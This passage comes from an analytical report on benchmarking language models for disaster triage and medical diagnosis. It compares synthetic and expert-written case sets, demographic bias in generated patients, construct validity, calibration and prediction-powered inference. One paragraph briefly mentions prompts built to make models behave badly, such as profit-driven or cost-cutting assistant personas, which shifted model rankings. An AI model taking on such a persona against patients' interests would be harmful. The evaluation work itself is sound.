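The large, balanced pool does make the problem easier to handle. If a model gets 90% of black cases right, the standard error of that figure is 17 percentage points with 3 cases and just over 1 point with 500. Researchers can then publish the accuracy for each colour, and a hospital can weight those figures to match the incidents it expects. Weights can't fill gaps within a colour, though. If none of the red cases depends on circulation, giving red more weight only makes the existing red cases count more.

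### Weighted vignettes from German triage records

*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) takes both its range of cases and their proportions from real records. The records come from the triage software used by Germany's medical on-call service, which people reach by calling 116117, online or at some emergency departments. The software asks patients a structured series of questions, then recommends how soon they need treatment and where. The service recorded about 3.2 million of these assessments in a year, and Seidel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50,000.

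They turned the sample into vignettes in four steps.

1. A language model for German text converted each patient's questions and answers into a list of numbers, so that similar assessments had similar numbers.
2. A clustering program repeatedly merged the most similar assessments. The researchers stopped at 593 clusters, since a finer division would have produced far more vignettes than people could review. They kept the 498 clusters with at least 30 assessments, and added 16 smaller ones that consisted entirely of emergencies.
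3. For each of these 514 clusters, another program started with the real assessment closest to the centre. It then changed some answers to bring the case closer to the centre and filled in more answers where it could. In 126 clusters, the real assessment remained unchanged.
4. GPT-4.1 put the answers into words, with instructions to add nothing.

Each vignette's weight is the number of assessments in its cluster. The median cluster had 65 of the 50,000 assessments, so its vignette represents about 4,100 contacts a year. If a triage tool gets that vignette wrong, the vignette's weight roughly indicates how many people the error could affect.

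The 514 clusters contain 96.8% of the sampled assessments. When Seidel and colleagues compared the vignettes with the full year of data, 90.1% of assessments were similar enough to match at least one vignette. The vignettes include 101 of the 121 symptoms that the software records, and each of the 20 missing symptoms occurred in fewer than 0.5% of the sampled assessments.

The proportions are less accurate, even after weighting:

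| Characteristic | Sampled assessments | Weighted vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Aged 9 to 13 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Aged 14 to 49 | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Aged 66 to 80 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Needs treatment as soon as possible | 43.9% | 50.5% |
| Doesn't need treatment within 24 hours | 14.0% | 7.7% |

These distortions arise because a single patient represents a whole cluster. If a cluster of headache patients has 57 women and 43 men, the representative will probably be a woman, and she will count for all 100. If this happens in many clusters, a modest majority in the records becomes a large one in the vignettes. In the sample, 84% of the women were in clusters with a female majority, but only 38% of the men were in clusters with a male majority.

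Giving the male vignettes more weight would correct the share of men, but it would also inflate the share of whatever complaints those men have. Seidel and colleagues suggest publishing the sex and age composition of each cluster instead. Another option would be to write male and female versions of every case that could apply to either sex, and split the case's weight between them.

The imbalance probably matters little for the German software. When Seidel and colleagues switched the patient's sex in the cases that weren't specific to one sex, the recommendation changed in only three, all involving urinary complaints. Language models may be more sensitive to such changes. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) varied the sex and race of the patients in 19 expert-written cases. This significantly changed how highly GPT-4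 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of them.

Matching real proportions can also mean that the most dangerous mistakes have little effect on the weighted score. The 16 small emergency clusters contain only 257 assessments, about 0.5% of the total weight, so a tool that failed on all 16 would lose about half a percentage point of weighted accuracy. Researchers would need to report the emergency cases separately.

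The vignettes aren't yet ready to serve as a benchmark. Seidel and colleagues checked 50 of them and found only one invented statement and four distorted ones among 761 questions and answers. But medical experts who did a preliminary review found contradictory timelines in some vignettes and missing details in others, such as how an accident happened. Combining the most typical answers from a cluster can also produce a combination rarely seen in real patients. The researchers plan to have physicians revise the vignettes and five medical experts agree on the answers. The revised vignettes will still describe people who contact an on-call service, who differ greatly from disaster victims.

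### Stereotyped patients

Without real records to draw on, a model tends to generate similar patients repeatedly. Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases for each of 18 conditions. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, 966 of the 1,000 patients were Black and 810 were Black women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect both sexes about equally, the patients were disproportionately men.

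Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in different groups made little difference, and asking it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients for every disease.

Later models that reason before answering did no better. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generating 36,000 cases. They compared each racial group's share of the generated patients with its share in US health data and counted a difference of more than 20 percentage points as a significant misrepresentation.

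| Model | Conditions with at least one racial group misrepresented | Median excess of Black patients (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 31 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so the comparison isn't exact, and all three models are well behind those of late 2026. But the results show that better reasoning doesn't automatically produce a more realistic range of patients. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but never a figure.

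This resembles what happened in the German clusters. Suppose 60% of the people with a disease are women. If a generator writes 1,000 separate cases and chooses the likeliest patient each time, all 1,000 will be women. Docking and colleagues found that both models consistently exaggerated the share of the majority sex.

The wording of these cases was fairly varied. On average, two cases from the same group shared 35% of their combined vocabulary, and fewer than 0.1% of pairs were near-duplicates. A researcher who checked only for repeated text would have found few problems.

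The pattern depends on the country and the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found too many male, Han Chinese, highly educated or well-paid patients in the generated cases. In one model's cases of high blood pressure, 79% of the patients were men, compared with 42% in national data. In the review by Zouakia and colleagues, only 8 of the 62 studies that evaluated their generated material assessed it for bias.

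Stereotyped cases can make a diagnostic benchmark misleading as well as unrepresentative. If nearly every sarcoidosis patient in the benchmark is a Black woman, a model can get those cases right partly by associating the disease with the patient's race and sex. Its score then doesn't measure whether it would recognise sarcoidosis in a White man.

START ignores age and sex, so stereotypes shouldn't make the Syn-STARTS answer key wrong. But the prompt lets the generator choose both, and seven of the nine printed patients are women. The green and red patients are all in their twenties, and the yellow and black ones are all 67 or older. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers may have picked them for other reasons. If the whole pool looked like this, however, a model that wrongly tended to tag elderly patients black would gain points on the black cases. The public data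 would make this easy to check.

### Choosing the patients before generating the text

A safer approach is to have a program choose each patient's characteristics and let the generator write only the text. Oren and colleagues did this for their PTSD vignettes, drawing ages evenly from 18 to 80, using eight world regions in similar numbers, and choosing the type of trauma independently of sex, age and ethnicity. The patients therefore cover many combinations of characteristics, but they don't match the patients in a real clinic, where trauma and background are related. Oren and colleagues accepted this mismatch deliberately so that those relationships wouldn't confound their comparison of generation methods.

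Fixing the characteristics did not stop the models from writing to a template. When given only a patient's background, the models wrote very similar vignettes for different patients with the same type of trauma. Oren and colleagues measured how strongly the texts grouped by the patient's individual pattern of symptoms and causes, relative to grouping by type of trauma. This ratio improved from 0.07 with plain prompting to 0.48 with the full method, which adds a graph of causes and statements based on real patients. A ratio below 1 suggests that the type of trauma still shaped the text more than the individual did.

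The full method also reduced differences in quality between groups of patients. A language model rated all the vignettes on a three-point scale, and the researchers measured the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. This gap fell from 0.092 to 0.013 points across types of trauma and from 0.021 to 0.009 across genders. Both gaps were small to begin with, and the 100 clinicians' ratings did not differ detectably between groups.

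The full method widened one gap between types of trauma, which was in how much of the PTSD theory the vignettes covered. The same language model checked how many of the theory's five components appeared in each vignette. The average share differed between types of trauma by at most 5 percentage points with plain prompting, but by 9 with the full method. Oren and colleagues think the theory fits stories of childhood trauma more naturally than stories of bereavement or illness, so the generator covers it more completely in stories of childhood trauma.

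They did not test whether the descriptions contain stereotypes, such as giving patients from one region the same personality or family life. They advise against using the vignettes to measure bias in other models until someone tests this.

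## How good a yardstick is the expert-written benchmark?

Comparing a synthetic set with an expert-written one makes sense only if the expert-written set measures the right thing. There are reasons to doubt that TRIAGE does, and patient records provide some direct evidence on whether medical exam questions do.

### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that it is meant to measure, which psychologists call the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that without it a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading". Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow several kinds of evidence for it from psychological testing. Applied to triage, they are:

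- Criterion validity: the scores predict something outside the test. Models that score well should also triage real patients well.
- Content validity: the items cover the subject. A START test with no patients who have poor circulation would fail here.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity: the scores don't simply follow those from tests of unrelated abilities.

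The correlation of 0.92 between Syn-STARTS and TRIAGE is evidence of convergent validity only. The doctors' source test is closer to a check of face validity, which is whether a test looks right, and neither comparison involves patients.

Two tests can also agree because they share a flaw. Both triage sets describe a patient in about 25 words, and any breathing rate they give has already been measured. A model that is good at reading short, tidy descriptions could do well on both and still fail with the scattered, contradictory reports of a real disaster.

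Even a high correlation between two tests says little about how the second would correlate with clinical performance. Call the correlation between synthetic and expert-written scores a, and the correlation between expert-written scores and clinical performance b. The correlation between synthetic scores and clinical performance can then lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

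If a is 0.92 and b is 0.60, the range is 0.24 to 0.87. The 0.60 is invented, because neither Kirch and colleagues nor Hagiwara and colleagues measured b for TRIAGE.

### What the scoring prompt asks for

Kirch and colleagues treat the right triage colour as the right moral choice, while Hagiwara and colleagues use the same cases and prompt to test how well models apply START. The score doesn't distinguish a model with bad priorities from one that lacks medical knowledge, such as the limit for capillary refill.

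The prompt doesn't mention START, and its general definitions sometimes lead to a different answer. One patient in the source material is a 39-year-old man with several superficial objects stuck in his thigh. Because he cannot walk, START doesn't allow him to be green (minor), and his card says yellow. But he fits the prompt's definition of "minor", which is relatively minor injuries that are unlikely to get worse over days, and in the exercise he goes home once his wounds are clean. A model that follows the prompt and answers "minor" therefore loses the point.

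People who did the original exercise had more help than the evaluated models. Brinley Rajagopal and colleagues first gave them a lecture on START, and instructors could supply further information about a patient. The published version of the exercise also includes a printed copy of the rules, which learners had suggested. The Syn-STARTS generator received the rules too, but the evaluated models did not.

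Both sets use the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the gap in scores, but it may lower scores more on TRIAGE. In most of the printed synthetic cases, the definitions and START give the same colour. For example, a woman with scratches who is walking around is green under both. The source cards for TRIAGE include an 82-year-old woman on a blood thinner with a large, bleeding head wound. START makes her green because she can walk, but few doctors would call her injury minor without it.

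Running both sets again with the five checks in the prompt would test this explanation. If the TRIAGE scores rose to match the synthetic ones, the gap would mostly reflect whether models apply START when the prompt doesn't include the checks. If the TRIAGE scores stayed low, the cause would more likely be the TRIAGE cases or their answers.

The prompt also affects the ranking. Kirch and colleagues tried prompts designed to make models behave badly. Claude 3 Opus did significantly better than GPT-4 when the prompt described a profit-driven doctor's assistant, and significantly worse when it described a cost-cutting healthcare assistant. Because the same expert-written cases can produce different rankings, a synthetic set can preserve TRIAGE's ranking only for a particular prompt.

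### Do the descriptions settle the answers?

Anyone can check the adult cases against the 55 public cards of the stadium exercise. The patients that Kirch and colleagues print all match cards word for word, but there are 54 adult cases and only 52 cards with a single colour. Of the other three cards, one says "red or black" and two have no colour because they describe security threats, such as a man wearing explosives. If all the adult cases come from these cards, Kirch and colleagues must have chosen at least two of the colours themselves.

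The table shows how many of the 52 descriptions contain the facts that START needs to reach the colour on the card.

| Colour on the card | Cards | What the description must contain | Cards that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 17 | The patient can walk | 10 |
| Yellow | 12 | Normal results on every check after walking | 0 |
| Red | 21 | At least one result that makes a patient red | 16 |
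| Black | 2 | No breathing after someone opens the airway | 0 |

Half the cards don't give enough information to determine the correct answer. The yellow cards are the worst, since only two give a breathing rate and neither mentions circulation. The count for red cards is lenient, because only one of the 16 states that the patient can't walk.

Syn-STARTS has the same fault in at least one case, the 75-year-old woman whose description omits her circulation. The doctors in the source test would not have found that omission odd beside cards like these. Because TRIAGE shares this fault, agreement with it can't show that the synthetic descriptions are complete.

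Some of the answers are hard to reconcile with one another. In the table below, "agonal breathing" means the irregular gasps of someone close to death.

| Patient | Condition | Colour on the card |
|---|---|---|
| Girl, 4 | Not breathing, heart rate of 40 | Red or black |
| Man, 42 | Has stopped breathing, very weak pulse | Black |
| Man, 76 | Not breathing on his own | Red |
| Young man | Agonal breathing, no pulse found | Black |
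| Man, 60 | Agonal breathing, altered mental state | Red |

These answers make more sense in the exercise, where each card continues after the first question. The 60-year-old and the 76-year-old both end up in the black zone after attempts to help them fail. A benchmark that keeps only the description and the first colour leaves out these later steps. TRIAGE has only three black cases, and they may well be the two black cards and the girl. A model that answered "red" for all three because nobody had yet opened the airway would get no credit for a reasonable decision.

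In another case, the card contradicts the START rules. A 56-year-old man with chronic lung disease is struggling with the smoke and breathing 25 times a minute, but he can walk. That makes him green at START's first check, yet the card lists him as yellow. Many doctors would probably also choose yellow.

### Three explanations for a low score

The question about the 82-year-old woman is hard but fair, because according to the text she can walk, which makes her green under START. If most of the errors on TRIAGE are on questions like this, the synthetic set is too easy and its higher scores overstate the models' ability.

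Another card describes a drunk 21-year-old with a deformed arm who is shouting that it hurts. He is green if he can walk, but the card doesn't say whether he can. If models lose most of their points on cases like his, the higher synthetic scores partly reflect clearer writing. Clearer writing improves a test of START more than it improves a test of disaster work, where responders often lack information, although a responder could see whether this man was walking.

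If the errors come from disputable answers, like the one for the man with lung disease, the synthetic scores may be more accurate, because a model that applied START perfectly would lose points on TRIAGE.

These explanations could account for the whole gap between Claude Opus 4's scores of 0.66 on TRIAGE and 0.92 on the synthetic cases. Suppose half of the TRIAGE cases contain enough information to determine the answer, as half of the cards do, and the model found these exactly as hard as the synthetic cases, getting 92% right. It would then need to match only 40% of the remaining answers to score 0.66 overall.

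Hagiwara and colleagues could check this by splitting each model's TRIAGE results into clear and unclear cases. They could also read the explanations that the prompt asks for but the accuracy score doesn't count. Kirch and colleagues print one such explanation, from GPT-3.5 under a hostile prompt, about a 13-year-old girl who had an object lodged in her buttock and could not walk. GPT-3.5 noted that she couldn't walk but still answered "minor", because it considered the injury relatively minor. It had read the facts correctly but wasn't applying START. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue more broadly for assessing a model's reasoning and the safety of its process as well as its final output.

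A human score on the same cards would help too, but Brinley Rajagopal and colleagues did not formally assess their learners. The nearest figure comes from *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, in which staff at Heidelberg University Hospital sorted 91 simulated casualties with 75.4% accuracy. The patients and procedure were different, so this isn't a target for TRIAGE, but it suggests that GPT-4's 0.72 may not be far below what trained people would achieve.

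### Answers that models may have seen

The stadium cards and their answers have been online since October 2020, so some models may have trained on them. Memorised answers would raise the scores on TRIAGE but not on the synthetic cases, so the real gap in difficulty could be larger than it looks. The low scores suggest that the models hadn't memorised much. Still, if one model had seen more of the cards than another, TRIAGE could rank them wrongly. Researchers could test for memorisation by changing the details that decide an answer. For example, they could state that the woman breathing 35 times a minute cannot walk, and lower her breathing rate to 20. The correct answer would then be yellow, and a model that still answered "red" might be recalling the original card.

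Few developers of medical benchmarks deal with this problem. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks using MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria. A language model scored each benchmark, and then three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics reviewed and adjusted the scores.

| Shortcoming | Benchmarks, out of 56 |
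|---|---|
| Don't address the risk that models have seen the data | 49 (88%) |
| Are not diverse or representative enough | 37 (66%) |
| Have no clear data audit or expert review | 31 (55%) |
| Don't follow any formal medical standard, such as the ICD disease codes | 28 (50%) |
| Don't build safety and fairness into the design | 25 (45%) |
| Measure only one dimension, such as accuracy | 19 (34%) |

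The third row matters most here, because using an existing benchmark as a yardstick means assuming that someone qualified has checked it. The figures may overstate the problem. Chen and colleagues relied on public documents, so a benchmark would score badly if its developers checked the data but didn't report doing so. Some criteria also matter little for a narrow test. START, for example, doesn't need disease codes.

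Chen and colleagues describe a "clinical disconnect", which they blame on developers choosing convenient sources, such as exam questions, over data from clinical work. The percentages they report describe how developers designed and documented the benchmarks, not whether models that score well also perform well in the clinic. On that question, they cite Alaa and colleagues.

### Exam questions compared with patient records

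Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for the correct answer, which was either a drug or a diagnosis, and selected ten doctors' notes where it appeared in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on the questions and the matching patient cases.

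Their main measure, α, is a model's accuracy on the patient cases that match the questions it got right. They found that α was only a little higher than the model's overall accuracy on patient cases, and concluded that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical one. But the overall accuracy already includes the cases counted in α. A clearer comparison is with the cases that match questions the model got wrong. If p is the model's accuracy on MedQA and every question counts equally, then

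accuracy on patient cases = p × α + (1 − p) × β,

where β is the accuracy after a wrong exam answer. The last column of the table comes from solving this equation for β.

| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases after a right exam answer (α) | Patient cases after a wrong exam answer (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
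| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Five of the seven models were at least 17 percentage points more accurate on the patient cases when they had answered the related MedQA question correctly than when they had answered it incorrectly. So a model's MedQA answers give some indication of which topics it can handle in practice.

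MedQA was no help in choosing between the models. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between scores on the exam questions and the patient cases as modest, but the figures in the table give −0.06, which is practically zero. With seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam questions and first on the patient cases. A synthetic set that reproduced the MedQA ranking perfectly would have led this medical centre to choose PMY MedLlama, which scored 12 points lower than Llama 3 on the centre's patient cases.

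The comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, although excluding its results raises the correlation only to 0.18. Two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching by the correct answer may not be the best method. MedQA questions are also multiple choice, while the patient cases were not, and the models' exam scores fell as the number of options increased. The difference in format may therefore explain the lower scores on patient cases as much as the patients themselves do.

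The content differed too. Real notes contained many more medical concepts than the exam vignettes, often ones irrelevant to the decision, and MedQA had more questions about diagnosis than about treatment. A synthetic set that closely imitated MedQA would probably inherit both differences.

### Expert-written cases or clinical data?

There is a good argument that expert-written cases are the best reference standard available for disaster triage. Records of real disasters are rare and incomplete, and the triage colours in them are whatever hurried responders chose. If staff in a planned exercise sort a quarter of the casualties wrongly, the tags from a real disaster would make a poor answer key unless experts reviewed them. Expert-written cases are also produced without language models, so they can reveal tendencies that several generators share.

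Alaa and colleagues would rather check benchmarks against clinical data. They propose that hospitals run public benchmarks alongside their own records and publish only the validation results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. A synthetic set could go through the same process without having to match an exam first. Ideally, the same models would answer real, expert-written and synthetic cases of the same kind. If scores on the synthetic cases followed scores on the real cases more closely than scores on the expert-written cases did, disagreement with the expert-written set would count in the synthetic set's favour. Real cases also need careful review, because a doctor's recorded decision may be wrong.

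The right standard depends on what the developers want to claim. They don't need patient records to show that a model can apply START, because the rules define the answer. Clinicians would only need to check the TRIAGE cases against the rules, add the missing signs and correct the inconsistent colours. The repaired set of 54 cases would be a much better standard for judging synthetic cases. A claim that a model is fit to triage or diagnose real patients goes well beyond START, and agreement with TRIAGE or MedQA is weak support for it without evidence from patients.

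## Uses that need less than full equivalence, and how to calibrate a synthetic set

Few people need a synthetic set to match an expert-written one in every respect. A hospital that only wants to rule out clearly inadequate models can use a much easier set, as long as those models still score poorly on it. The table lists the properties needed for five common uses.

| Use | What the synthetic set needs | What it can do without |
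|---|---|---|
| Screening out weak models | Mostly correct answers; the right order for models that are far apart | Equal difficulty, an exact case mix |
| Choosing between close rivals | Correct answers; the right order for similar models; no self-bias; a suitable case mix | Equal difficulty |
| Finding one model's error pattern | Correct answers; cases that cover the situations of interest | Agreement with expert-set scores, equal difficulty, a realistic case mix |
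| Testing how a changed detail alters an answer | Pairs that differ only in that detail; cases on which the answer could change | Agreement with expert-set scores, equal difficulty and sometimes even an answer key |
| Claiming a safe absolute accuracy | Every property, plus evidence that the expert-written set reflects real patients | Nothing |

All five uses need cases that make medical sense, but none requires doctors to be unable to tell who wrote them.

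### Screening, choosing and finding errors

The Syn-STARTS cases are good enough for screening if the pass mark is low. Any pass mark between 0.21 and 0.58 would remove Mistral-7B and keep the other five models. A pass mark of 0.75 would also remove Claude 3 Haiku but keep GPT-3.5, although the two tied on TRIAGE. A hospital could therefore use the synthetic cases to reject models that fail badly, then compare the rest on expert-written cases.

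Choosing between systems of similar quality is much harder, because a synthetic set can suit one good system better than another. The risk is probably smaller when the systems use the same language model. In the retrieval study by van Elburg and colleagues, synthetic questions were useful for choosing how many passages to retrieve but not for choosing the model that wrote the answers.

Researchers can find a model's error pattern by varying the cases systematically and seeing where it fails. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) generated 45 vignettes of patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The evidence varied in how strongly it favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave each vignette to the small model gpt-4.1-nano with three versions of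 the prompt.

The model was right in 93.5% of the 108 trials that had a correct answer, but in only four of the nine where moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type disease came with conflicting signs. Those nine trials produced five of its seven errors, and the other two came from cases with moderate evidence for the same diagnosis and missing information. The overall score does not show this weakness. The nine trials used only three vignettes, though, so the next step would be to generate many more vignettes of that kind.

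An error on a synthetic case with a correct answer key is a real error, however the model would score on an expert-written set. Finding no errors is weaker evidence, because the generator may never have produced the cases that would cause them.

A claim that a tool's absolute accuracy is high enough to be safe depends heavily on which cases are in the test, even when clinicians write them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written vignettes, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. But the emergency vignettes covered only two situations, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with four textbook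 emergencies, such as stroke, the tool made no such error in 128 responses.

Combining the two tests would give an error rate of 17% instead of 52%. The asthma result is still a serious finding about asthma, but neither percentage is the tool's error rate for emergencies in general. Measuring that rate would require a representative sample of emergencies.

### Paired variants of one case

A paired test changes only one detail of a case. Suppose a patient in the yellow category is 30 years old in one version and 80 in the other. START ignores age, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. If the edit instead raises the patient's breathing rate from 28 to 34, the answer should change from yellow to red.

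Paired vignettes don't need to match the difficulty of an expert-written set, because the comparison is between two versions of the same case, and whatever else makes the case easy or hard is present in both. A pair whose answer should stay the same doesn't need an answer key, since any change in the answer is informative.

McCalla and colleagues used this design to look for demographic bias in their eating disorder vignettes. Each vignette opened with a short description of the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age group, income, English and place of residence. The clinical text that followed was identical within each pair. They gave all 1,152 vignettes to ten language model versions and asked for a single diagnosis for each.

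The table shows the results for the ambiguous vignettes.

| Patient's race or ethnicity | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | not given as a percentage, but lower odds than for White patients |

All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White patients. Only the ambiguous vignettes could reveal this bias, because the models diagnosed anorexia in almost every patient in the clear ones. Paired cases therefore need to be hard enough for the answer to change, and the size of the change may differ from one set of cases to another.

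The models diagnosed depression in none of the 720 responses for White women, but the overall figure for White patients implies that they did so in about half of the responses for White men. That difference is surprisingly absolute for ten models from five developers, and it needs checking. The vignettes are public, so someone could check whether the clinical text is the same for both sexes.

When a model changes its answer after researchers edit a detail, that detail may not be the reason. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that alters about as many words. When they applied this method to an earlier study of gender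 and writing style in medical cases, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect.

McCalla and colleagues had no paraphrase baseline. Random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain their main result, because it would not push so many answers in the same direction. But they used one fixed term for each group, and "Latine" is much rarer than "Hispanic" or "Latino". Repeating the test with those words would show how much of the effect depends on the term.

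An edit can also change the medical meaning by accident. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, therefore kept only pairs for which most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. The models still did worse on the edited versions. *MamaBench* (2026) instead tests models on 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases in which a minimal edit should change the diagnosis, so each version needs its own correct answer. Clinicians wrote and reviewed them all. For START, a program could calculate both answers from the vital signs.

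### Calibrating synthetic scores

If the synthetic cases are easier, researchers can try to correct the scores. They test some models on both sets, fit a straight line to the results, and use the line to predict how other models would score on the expert-written set:

predicted expert-set score = a + b × synthetic score

Fitting this line by least squares to the six models that Hagiwara and colleagues tested gives a = 0.212 and b = 0.511. (This is a new calculation from their published scores.) GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 0.85 on the synthetic cases, so the line predicts the same TRIAGE score for both:

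0.212 + 0.511 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

GPT-4 actually scored 0.72 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.57. The line was fitted partly to these two models, but refitting it to the other four gives almost the same line and the same prediction. No formula based on the synthetic score alone could separate them. Calibration can correct for cases that are easier for every model, but not for cases that suit one model better than another.

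The line improves the absolute scores. Fitting it to five models at a time and predicting the sixth gives an average error of 8 points, compared with a 16-point gap between the raw scores. But for the five models other than Mistral-7B, the average error is 6 points, and predicting each one's score as the average TRIAGE score of the other four is equally accurate without any synthetic cases. Some of that error comes from TRIAGE's small size.

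For a new model with a synthetic score of 0.85, the 95% prediction interval on TRIAGE runs from about 0.45 to 0.84. The slope is also unreliable. It falls from 0.51 to 0.27 when Mistral-7B is left out of the fit, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 1.0. Even a model that got every synthetic case right would have a predicted TRIAGE score of only 0.72, which GPT-4 has already reached, so the fitted line is of little use for models better than the ones used to fit it.

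*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line between 34 models' scores on a coding test and a science test. The correlation is 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval still extends 16 points either side of the line. Adding more models would make the line more certain, but it wouldn't remove the scatter around it.

Using several tests works better than using one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built BenchPress, a program that predicts missing scores from known ones. In one experiment, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of that improvement is automatic, because they counted the known scores as predictions with no error.

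In another experiment, BenchPress correctly ordered 84% of model pairs on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart. That is good enough for shortlisting models. The benchmarks were mostly ordinary ones rather than synthetic copies of one expert-written set, so a medical version would need its own test.

Calibration makes little sense for Syn-STARTS because anyone can run a new model directly on the 54 TRIAGE cases. A direct run gives an interval of about 12 points either side, compared with about 20 when the TRIAGE score is predicted from the synthetic one. Writing the cases is the expensive part of an expert-written set, and TRIAGE is already written. Calibration is more useful when the expert-written cases are hard to reuse, for example because a hospital has to keep them private.

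### Combining human checks with machine judgements

Researchers can also use a small number of human judgements to correct a large number of machine judgements. The usual method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). In its simplest form,

estimate = machine average on unchecked cases + (human average − machine average on checked cases).

The part in brackets estimates how far the machine's judgements are off, on average.

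Suppose a model answers 2,000 synthetic triage cases whose answer key may contain mistakes. Doctors work out the correct triage colours for 200 of the cases, chosen at random. The model matches the key on 90% of the 1,800 unchecked cases. On the 200 checked cases, it matches the key 91% of the time but the doctors' answers only 86% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 0.90 + (0.86 − 0.91) = 0.85.

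The doctors' 200 cases alone would give an estimate of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.8 percentage points. If the doctors disagree with the key about whether the model was right on 14 of the 200, PPI narrows the interval to ±3.9 points. That is as precise as having the doctors check about 310 cases.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of PPI to test language model systems, specifically software that looks up documents before answering. The researchers generated synthetic questions and answers to train small judge models, not to replace the test questions. The judges then marked each system's responses, and the researchers used about 150 or more human-labelled examples to correct the results. They report needing 78% fewer human labels than a method based on labels alone. The main ranking tests used artificial systems with known success rates, made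 by mixing good and bad responses.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) multiply the machine judgements by a factor between 0 and 1, so that poor judgements count for less. When they used PPI to estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers, they gained about as much precision as they would have from 50% more human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed factor, even if the machine judgements are biased, but PPI saves little human work when the judgements are poor.

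PPI does not correct for unrepresentative cases. The "synthetic data" in the title of Boyeau and colleagues' paper are machine-made labels on real inputs, and the method assumes that the checked and unchecked inputs come from the same source. In the triage example, 0.85 is the model's accuracy on synthetic cases with corrected answers, and the model could still score 0.66 on expert-written cases.

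Reweighting the cases might not solve this problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for consumers, distinguishes between the wrong mix of people and the wrong responses from each kind of person. Weights can correct only the mix. Similarly, giving black-tag cases the right weight in a triage set won't help if models find the synthetic descriptions of dying patients easier to classify.

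A different design could correct for the wording. Researchers would start with 2,000 lists of vital signs, have the generator write a narrative for each, and have clinicians write their own narratives for a random 200. The model's results on the generated narratives would serve as the machine judgements, and its results on the clinicians' narratives would serve as the human ones. PPI would estimate the model's accuracy on clinician-written descriptions of all 2,000 patients. If the results on the two narratives for a patient correlated at 0.5, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 260 clinician-written narratives alone. This is a modest gain over 200, and the estimate would still depend on having a suitable range of patients.

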